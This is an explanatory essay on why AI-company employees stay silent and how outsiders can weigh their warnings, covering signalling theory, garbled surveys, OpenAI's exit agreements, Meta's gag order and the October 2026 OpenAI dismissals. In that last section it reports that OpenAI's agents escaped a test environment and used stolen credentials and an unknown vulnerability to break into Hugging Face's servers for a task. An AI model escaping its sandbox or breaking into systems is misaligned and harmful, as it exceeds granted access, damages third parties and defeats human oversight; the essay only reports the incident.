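Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who has to choose a job for her. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding, better-paid job regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing. When their interests partly overlap, she can truthfully convey a rough idea of her ability.

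When Calder says its model "passed our safety tests", it is like the Sally who wants the better job, because it would like the public to believe this whether or not the tests were sound. The tester's interests are less obvious. If she only wants to keep dangerous models off the market, a false alarm would do her no good, but she may also be angry about a missed promotion. Farrell and Rabin think that people sensibly begin with the ordinary meaning of what someone says and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

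A costly signal is an action that reveals what someone knows or believes because a person who knew or believed otherwise would not find it worth taking. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s. For a warning to be informative, the penalty for speaking must do more than be large. It must deter insincere or mistaken speakers more than those who are right, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table. This may happen if a tester with documents expects to be vindicated while a colleague with only a hunch does not. But a company might also punish well-founded warnings more harshly, because they do it more damage. If warnings came in 4% of hazardous cases and 1% of harmless ones, a warning would raise the chance of a hazard to only 31%.

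A sacrifice is also better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI risk two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That is a good reason to think he meant what he said, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He feared where the AI race is heading, but he had no misconduct to report and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors.

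*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 43% and 57% of its whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers and that only 13% reported anonymously. The paper drew its cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it probably leaves out people who reported something quietly and kept their jobs.

Listeners may give warnings less weight when employees are protected from retaliation. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game with an employer who could misbehave, an employee who could report it and a prosecutor who could investigate. In one version, the employer could dismiss an employee who reported. In another, filing a report guaranteed the employee's job, which gave unproductive employees a reason to make false reports. Protection produced more reports, as expected, but prosecutors became less responsive to them,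 and the predicted fall in misbehaviour rarely occurred. Further versions of the game showed that false reports could not fully explain the prosecutors' caution. In the first two rows of the table, a warning is worth the same, but an audience that reacts like these prosecutors would give too little weight to a warning from the company where speech is safe.

### Why blurring the source can produce more information

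Acting on a report can expose the person who made it, which is a problem even for a regulator that believes every report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three parties: someone who may misbehave, a potential whistleblower who observes that person's behavior, and an authority that wants to intervene but can't verify the whistleblower's report.

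Suppose a regulator inspects Calder whenever the tester reports a problem and never otherwise. Calder can threaten to end her career if an inspector ever arrives. The threat is very effective because she can be certain of avoiding the punishment by keeping quiet, and if it works, Calder never has to carry it out. The regulator's policy has then stopped the reports it relies on, and the regulator may conclude from the silence that all is well.

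Now suppose the regulator inspects Calder in 70% of the quarters when it receives a report and in 20% of the quarters when it doesn't. An inspector's arrival no longer proves that the tester spoke. If Calder punishes her after every inspection, her risk of punishment is 20% if she stays silent and 70% if she reports. Reporting adds 50 percentage points to her risk instead of 100. Calder also has to punish loyal employees after routine visits, which makes the threat harder to sustain. The percentages are illustrative, but in the model any successful policy must blur the information in this way, which economists call garbling. The regulator wastes some inspections and fails to act on some true reports, but it receives reports that it otherwise wouldn't.

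In the same model, a rise in reports could mean more misconduct or less fear, because the number of reports depends partly on how the authority treats them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still learn from unverifiable reports which policies work, provided it allows for this effect.

Boudreau and colleagues tried a version of garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A worker with a complaint on record could therefore plausibly say that the system had generated it.

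Researchers can estimate how many workers report harassment without knowing who they are, because they know how many complaints the survey recorded automatically. Suppose it automatically records complaints for 200 of 1,000 workers and ends up with 246. The other 46 came from the 800 workers whose answers were left unchanged, so about 6% of them reported harassment. An older method asked people to roll a die and say "yes" on certain numbers, but frightened people can ignore the die and say "no".

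When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Garbling raised those figures by 290%, 271% and 45% respectively. Chatting to workers to build rapport, or not recording which team they belonged to, had weak effects. A manager relying on the direct survey would have badly underestimated the most serious abuse.

This would be harder to do with a warning about an AI model. Garbling can hide whether a worker answered "yes", but not who wrote a detailed account of three test runs that only a few people know about. A garbled survey might tell outsiders how many of Calder's employees believe the company has misreported a test, without telling them which test or what went wrong. Garbling also works less well in small groups, where the random complaints can make the real ones hard to detect. Boudreau and colleagues reduced that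 problem by fixing the number of automatic complaints, but this gives workers less protection if the data leak.

### Why many employees can be worth little more than one

Even at a company with 5,000 employees, silence is weaker evidence of safety if each person sees only part of a hazard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists people who might know about a large computing project that a developer had hidden from inspectors, including researchers, data-centre builders, maintenance and security staff, chip suppliers, and employees in finance and law. An accountant might see an unusual electricity bill while an engineer sees a cluster of chips with no stated purpose, and neither would have much to report. If such gaps in knowledge halved the chance of a warning in the safe-speech example, from 80% to 40%, silence would lower the chance of a hazard to only 6.9% instead of 2.4%.

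Employees may also share a mistake, because people who trained together and read the same papers can reach the same view without checking it independently. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the estimate of AI risk given by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, was a personal judgement rather than a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Shared beliefs can also keep employees silent, since nobody will think to report a weak test if everyone in the field considers it normal.

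Mills's sources are useful here because they don't agree about everything. They describe the strongest models as very hard to control, but some think the problem is fixable and others want companies to stop training new models. Outsiders should give more weight to the difficulty, which some of them have seen firsthand, than to either conclusion.

Outsiders can easily overcount warnings that employees repeat from one another. If a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, and each warning is eight times as likely if it is real than if it isn't, one employee's warning raises that chance to 47%. A second employee who finds the problem independently raises it to about 88%, but if the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 47%. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed one letter in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*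 (2026), but their signatures are not 1,100 separate observations. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder also signed, so signing probably took their staff less courage than it would have if those leaders had opposed the letter.

People may even time their reports according to what they expect others to do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims. When a conviction carries a very heavy punishment, each victim becomes more willing to report if they expect the others to. Their reports then depend on guesses about one another as well as on what happened to them, and can become almost uninformative. An employee who will sign a petition only after 200 colleagues have signed is in a similar position.

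Employees can have financial reasons to reassure the public or to warn it. Those who own shares gain when investors are optimistic, so outsiders should discount their reassurances and take their criticism more seriously. But some people suspect that warnings about AI's power are advertising. Coxon said the fears of people in the industry were "not a marketing stunt", and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Rewards for whistleblowers could also tempt employees to make false allegations against their employer.

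AI company employees are a self-selected group among the people who understand AI. Someone who thinks the work is reckless may never apply, or may leave quietly after a few months, and the colleagues who remain will be more comfortable with the risks. Safety teams, however, may attract people who were already worried. Employees who agree to talk to journalists are a further self-selected group. It is hard to say which way these effects bias the evidence overall, but the number of worried employees is a poor guide to how likely they are to be right.

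### What makes a warning stronger

First-hand knowledge matters most when the dispute is about what happened. A colleague who heard about the three runs from Calder's tester adds almost nothing to her account, even if he is equally sincere. The tester herself witnessed only the tests. If she also says that the model will cause a disaster, outsiders should judge that prediction as they would any other expert's.

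When an employee makes a specific, checkable claim, her motives can become almost irrelevant. If an evaluator finds the questions she says Calder dropped and the model fails them, it doesn't matter that she was passed over for promotion. The two OpenAI employees' complaint about monitoring was checkable because someone with access could have examined the monitoring before the breach. But precise details also make it easier for a company to work out who spoke.

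Agreement helps when people reached it separately, ideally from different kinds of evidence. If a Calder engineer who has never met the tester finds deleted results on a server, that supports the tester's account far more than 50 signatures under it.

But it would be a mistake to require several witnesses before taking a warning seriously. Among teams at the Bangladeshi manufacturer where at least one member had suffered a given type of harassment, a second member had suffered it too in only 17% of teams for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring more than one accuser would miss most cases. Calder's tester may likewise be the only person both able and willing to describe all three runs. An evaluator who could get the missing questions would learn more by putting them to the model than by waiting for someone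 else to come forward.

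## What keeps employees of AI companies from speaking?

The tester at Calder, the imaginary company whose model passed on the third run, could have good reasons to keep quiet even if no manager threatened her. She has signed contracts, she may hold shares that she can't sell yet, and her visa may depend on her job. She may also like her colleagues, or doubt that anyone would act on what she said.

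### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

Technology companies routinely make employees promise to keep internal information secret. They have a legitimate reason, since a departing engineer could otherwise take a model's design to a competitor. Executives also worry that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. But the same promise usually covers evidence about safety. The scores from Calder's first two runs are as confidential as the model's design, and a tester who isn't a lawyer may not know whether the law makes an exception for the scores.

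A non-disparagement agreement goes further than ordinary confidentiality terms because it forbids even criticism that uses no secret information. Suppose the tester leaves Calder and finds its public announcement unconvincing. Confidentiality terms would let her say so, as any outside biologist could, but a non-disparagement agreement would not. If she also had to keep the agreement itself secret, outsiders might assume she was silent because she was satisfied.

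### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been giving departing staff an agreement of this kind. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter, who had seen the document. The agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. A separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep that equity.

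Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused. He described his decision on the online forum LessWrong, and press coverage followed. AIWI, a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a LessWrong post's claim that more than 500 former employees were already under such terms.

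Within a day or so of the Vox article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature on them, which made it harder to believe that he hadn't known, although executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

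The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and its effects outlasted the reversal. One former employee later explained that they still seemed obliged not to mention the agreement after OpenAI had released them from it. They said nothing in public until human resources gave permission.

A second dispute was about reporting concerns to regulators. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, to investigate OpenAI. In July 2024, according to Transformer, insiders objected that the company's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. The allegation was in one way more serious than the one about exit terms. Someone who can't criticise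 a company publicly may still be able to go to a regulator, but having to ask permission first would alert the company and let it refuse.

### The choice Kokotajlo faced

If $2 million was 85% of the wealth of Kokotajlo's family, losing it would have left them with about $350,000. He couldn't know whether OpenAI would carry out its threat. If he had put the chance at 10%, his expected loss would have been $200,000.

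That average understates the problem for someone with so much at stake. Economists often assume that losing a given share of your wealth hurts equally whether you are rich or poor. On that assumption, if *p* is the chance of losing 85% of your wealth, the gamble is as bad as losing this share of it for certain:

1 − 0.15<sup>*p*</sup>

With a 10% chance, the answer is about 17% of the family's wealth, or roughly $400,000, twice the expected loss. With a 50% chance, it is about 61%, or $1.4 million. The probabilities are invented, but they show how a threat that would probably not be carried out can still be very effective.

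By refusing to sign, he kept the freedom to criticise OpenAI, and most of the benefit of that criticism would go to strangers. A colleague who had no plans to say anything could sign and lose almost nothing, so the hundreds of signatures are poor evidence of what those people thought of OpenAI's safety work. Someone deciding whether to sign also couldn't easily learn what had happened to others, because those who had signed couldn't discuss it.

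Kokotajlo's gamble succeeded largely because of publicity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered little protection. An employee with a less newsworthy story or a less famous employer couldn't count on the same attention.

### The Right to Warn letter

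On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two came from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
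2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give a name. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's models, but the signers say confidentiality terms prevent them from giving details, so the lack of detail is not evidence against that claim.

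The fourth principle is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. The principle would not protect employees if the company made that judgment, but if employees made it, someone who was merely impatient could release trade secrets.

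OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, while Google declined to comment. By then OpenAI had dropped the exit terms that the first principle ruled out. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and in October it added a similar promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

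Much less is known about other companies' contracts. According to AIWI's campaign statement *Call on AI Companies*, in the summer of 2025 five of six companies had not published even their whistleblowing policies, with OpenAI the exception. Anthropic has since published its policy and OpenAI has updated its own, but when Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, whether they would publish theirs, neither replied. A policy also gives employees weaker protection than a contract. AIWI points out that an employee who reports a breach of a company's safety framework may have no legal protection unless the company has given the employee a right to enforce its promise in court.

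### Silence after publication

Meta, which also develops frontier models, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee, after she published her criticism. She was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017, and she promised in her severance agreement not to disparage it. In her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she accused executives of sexual harassment and of helping the Chinese government censor critics. That same month, Meta won an emergency ruling from a private arbitrator that temporarily stopped her from promoting the book (Insurance Journal, 2025).

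The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, KQED reports. He did not have to decide whether the book was accurate. According to the writers' organisation PEN America, the order barred her from criticising the company whether her allegations were true or false. Meta calls the allegations false and defamatory, and says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

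Fortune (2026) reports that Meta wants a Facebook whistleblower to pay $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. In March 2026, Meta asked for a further $1,500 per violation as a sanction, according to PPC Land. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* describes Meta's argument that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. At $50,000 each, 16 breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the payout.

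Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress because she needed to keep her health insurance after life-threatening complications in childbirth. In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to lift the order. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay (2026) cite Meta's public commitments not to enforce non-disparagement agreements. The order was still in force on 26 November, when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London and had to avoid discussing her book directly, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

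The former Meta employee's publisher could go on promoting her book, so her allegations stayed public despite the order. But readers who see Meta's denials can't hear her answer them, which makes both sides' accounts harder to test. The order also affects speech that Meta might never have challenged. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes her on rehearsing sentences: "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter."

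### What an employee can lose with the job

Equity can keep people quiet even without a special clause. Employees lose unvested shares when they leave, and holders of vested shares in a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. Calder could therefore let the tester keep her shares but prevent her from selling them. The sums can be enormous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* cites Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

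Most American employees, including most of OpenAI's, work at will, which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't illegal. Calder could therefore dismiss the tester without proving that she had done anything wrong. To win a legal challenge, she would have to show that Calder dismissed her for an unlawful reason, and Calder holds most of the records.

She might also have to take her case to arbitration, where a decision-maker outside the courts hears the dispute, usually behind closed doors. A 2022 US law lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court even if they have agreed to arbitrate. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes a former Meta employee who tried to use that law for his retaliation claims. A federal judge ruled that he could not, because his suit did not adequately allege harassment.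 A court case about Calder's tests would probably leave a public file that a journalist or regulator could read, whereas arbitration might compensate the tester without the public learning anything.

For an employee on a work visa, losing the job can mean leaving the country. Holders of the H-1B visa, common among US technology workers, generally have up to 60 days after their employment ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that when 26 Meta workers challenged their layoffs, a judge indicated that he wouldn't immediately stop most of the layoffs, but would look more closely at four people on work visas who might suffer irreparable harm. That case was about layoffs rather than speech, but a visa holder fired for reporting a concern could also have to leave the country.

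Employees who speak out can struggle to find another job in a small field. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, estimates in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the core of frontier AI to see its most serious problems. They know one another, and a tester with a reputation for going to the press might find former Calder managers interviewing her elsewhere. But AI companies compete hard for researchers and may overlook a candidate's quarrel with a rival company. Outcomes have varied widely for the six named whistleblowers AIWI has profiled. Three founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, received about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

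### Loyalty and unclear rules

Some employees keep quiet because they believe in what their company is doing. Even the *Right to Warn* signatories began by affirming AI's potential to bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity". If the tester thinks Calder is more careful than its competitors, she may worry that a scandal would let a worse company take the lead. She might be right, but the same reasoning would excuse silence about almost anything short of a catastrophe. Koch adds that most insiders are on good terms with their employers, so consulting a whistleblowing lawyer feels extreme.

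Others don't know what the rules allow. Koch says some insiders were unsure whether they could take a concern to their board. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and says the company removed him from the programme after he took his concerns to its board. Talking to outsiders is riskier still, because asking a researcher at another organisation a technical question may reveal something confidential. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal has added to the doubt.

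A company can add to this uncertainty by searching for the sources of leaks. AIWI's case collection includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out who could have seen leaked information that appeared in news stories. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. A company may reasonably want to know who is leaking its secrets, but an employee with a safety concern cannot know whether the search will stop at trade secrets.

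Anonymous speech continues all the same. AIWI found 16 cases in a year in which insiders took concerns to journalists without giving their names.

### Fear and futility

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that whole workforces can fall silent when employees come to share the beliefs that speaking about problems is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. They traced these beliefs partly to managers who dislike criticism and assume that they know best. The paper was theoretical and presented no data. In 2003, Morrison and Milliken interviewed 40 employees with Patricia Hewlin, and 85% recalled an occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. About a quarter said they had kept quiet because speaking seemed futile, slightly more than cited fear of punishment. Fear of looking like a troublemaker,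 or of damaging a relationship, was more common than either.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, has measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In 1999 she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking whether people agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams that felt safer did more to learn from errors, and this learning was associated with better performance. In an earlier study of hospital units, she had found to her surprise that units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

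Both studies dealt with ordinary workplaces, where a mistake seldom involves a trade secret or $2 million in shares. The cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* come closer to those stakes. Of its 30 whistleblowers, at least 13 feared retaliation, at least 12 doubted that anyone would act, and at least 14 faced social consequences. These are minimums because the records were often unclear. Where the researchers could tell either way, 12 of 17 whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act and 13 of 18 feared retaliation. All 30 spoke anyway, so the figures can't show which obstacle keeps more people from speaking.

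There is little direct evidence from AI staff. Koch described early results from an anonymous AIWI survey of frontier company employees in 2025. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and 55% did not know that their company said it had a whistleblowing policy. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it. AIWI distributed the survey through its own network as well as a public call, and the last result would mean far less if only a handful of people responded. AIWI also drew on conversations with about 170 governance researchers and some insiders, but most of them did not work at the companies. AIWI has since developed a new survey of frontier company staff with Coventry University.

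Insiders seem to fear more than dismissal. One told AIWI that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A law against dismissal would do little for that person if the punishment were a duller project or fewer invitations to meetings.

Fear and a sense of futility need different remedies. If Calder's tester is afraid, anonymity, secure equity or a credible promise not to punish her could help. If she thinks nobody will act, these protections may not persuade her to report without evidence that earlier reports led to something, such as the figures on reports received and resolved that AIWI wants companies to publish. Those figures wouldn't reassure a colleague whose visa depended on the job. If the tester isn't sure that three test runs are a scandal, she needs an expert to ask. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to provide one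 by letting insiders ask independent specialists questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

A company can make speaking up seem futile without punishing anyone. After OpenAI's executives answered the warning about poor monitoring by saying that the tests had to move fast, a colleague could reasonably have concluded that raising a concern was safe but made no difference.

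## How can outsiders tell retaliation from ordinary discipline?

A dismissal is retaliation only if the company fired the employee at least partly for raising a concern. Outsiders can often see that an employee spoke up and then lost a job, but they can't see why. The company knows the reason but would prefer to give an innocent one, and the employee may sincerely but wrongly believe it was retaliation. This problem arose at OpenAI in October 2026 over three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

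### The October dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where Korbak was their technical contact. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), at the end of August.

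The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. In a statement that day, OpenAI accused the researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and gave no further details. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (AFP, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

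The researchers' explanations differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while this one was under way, and that he tried to follow the policies as they stood.

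Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. Because her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, she says, she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

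All three deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information, which reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model had raised security concerns. They say the article damaged their own work. They also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised it with them.

A more specific allegation appeared later in the month. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. This account is second-hand, and the researchers could have used the setting either to hide a leak or to protect their messages in case a phone was stolen. The setting may also have erased messages that could have shown whether they leaked anything.

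The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. But Korbak could hardly have been METR's technical contact without telling it things the public didn't know. So the two sides may agree on much of what he sent, but not on whether he was authorized to send it.

In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify the policy, the information, its recipients or any harm that followed. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and, according to AFP, claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. Both claims may be true, but outsiders cannot check them. The researchers' case is also incomplete, because they argue in their letter that they followed the norms of their jobs but do not identify a particular warning for which OpenAI punished them. If they are right about the norms, the dismissals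 were unfair, but an employer can unfairly punish an honest mistake for reasons unrelated to the employee's views on safety.

The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI on 29 October also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. As members of the minority party they could not issue a subpoena, so OpenAI was free to decline.

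The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists METR among four organisations whose staff will assess its safety work from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of partners. METR's inclusion is evidence against OpenAI having wanted to drop it. OpenAI may still have wanted tighter control over how its staff talked to METR, which could be sensible or worrying.

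### Why a company needs confidentiality

OpenAI has strong reasons to police sensitive information. A technique that was expensive to develop may take only a few sentences to explain to a competitor. Security flaws are even more urgent to protect, because anyone who learns of one before it is fixed can exploit it, as the agents that reached Hugging Face did with a previously unknown vulnerability. An executive's inbox may contain colleagues' salaries, medical details or complaints about them, and they have a right to privacy regardless of their views on AI risk.

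Work with evaluators needs confidentiality because evaluators see so much. A company that gives METR secret material has to know what it shared and with whom. Records also protect the evaluator, because if employees message an investigator privately during an inquiry, readers of the final report can't tell how far those conversations shaped it. And after a break-in at another company, OpenAI might have to preserve relevant messages for a lawsuit, which is hard if they are deleted automatically.

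Raising a concern cannot excuse every breach. Suppose Calder's tester reports the first two test runs to the board and a week later emails the model's design to a friend. Calder should dismiss her for the leak. If raising a concern gave her immunity, anyone who expected to lose their job could raise one to protect themselves. The researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition on pacing AI development, so the immunity would cover many people, some with access to the company's most sensitive work.

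OpenAI would also struggle to defend itself publicly, even if it were right. Describing the confidential information could reveal it, and describing an employee's conduct could invite a lawsuit. An employer might therefore publish the same short statement whether its case is good or bad.

### Earlier disputes

Similar arguments followed three earlier departures. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to the launch of "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on methods for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Timnit Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google until December 2020.

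| Case | Concern raised | Stated reason | Evidence available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni (OpenAI, 2026) | Models were becoming harder to monitor, and outside experts needed close contact with staff | Breaking policies on sensitive information | Statements from both sides and second-hand reports about Signal chats | OpenAI stands by the dismissals |
| Safety executive (OpenAI, 2026) | "Adult mode" and risks to children | Sexual discrimination against a male employee | The timing, her denial and OpenAI's statement that her concerns played no part | She lost her job, and the two sides disagree about why |
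| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI, 2024) | Weak protection against theft of OpenAI's secrets | Leaking information | Press reports, his own account and OpenAI's denial that his concerns led to his dismissal | He published essays on AI and founded an investment firm |
| Gebru (Google, 2020) | Bias, environmental costs and other harms of large language models | Google said it had accepted her resignation, and criticised her paper and an email to colleagues | Emails from both sides, and the paper itself | She published the paper and founded a research institute |

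When news of Aschenbrenner's dismissal broke, Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what OpenAI thought he had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the dismissal to an internal power struggle, since he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. Outsiders then had a third possible motive for the firing to consider, one largely unrelated to leaks or safety warnings.

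Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. Balesni gave a very similar explanation two years later. OpenAI could argue that staff should have learned from the earlier case that removing details doesn't make a document safe to share, while a critic could argue that the company has twice treated ordinary consultation as a leak.

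Outsiders know most about Gebru's case. Google managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and proposed to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and she said it had fired her. Because the emails were public, the two sides argued mostly about how to describe events, not whether they had happened. But the emails could not show what Google would have done if the paper had praised its products.

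Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like the one in the "adult mode" case was retaliation. The main public evidence for their reading of that case is timing. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal, discrimination, is separate from the executive's objection to the launch. A discrimination complaint made before she objected would help OpenAI considerably, and one that appeared only afterwards would help her.

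### How courts separate motives

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone out of revenge, so courts usually have to infer the motive, starting with the timing. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the complaint and the punishment were "very close" in time, and cited rulings that had found three or four months too long. It also said that an employer going ahead with a plan it already had is not evidence of retaliation.

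The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee raises concerns often. If Calder's tester complains once in three years and Calder dismisses her at a random moment in that period, the chance that the dismissal falls in the month after her complaint is only 1 in 36. If she raises a concern every month, as a safety researcher well might, any dismissal will come within a month of one.

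Courts also compare how the employer treated similar employees, ideally someone who broke the same rule but had raised no concern. In Gebru's case, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, criticised her paper for ignoring relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held her to an unusual standard.

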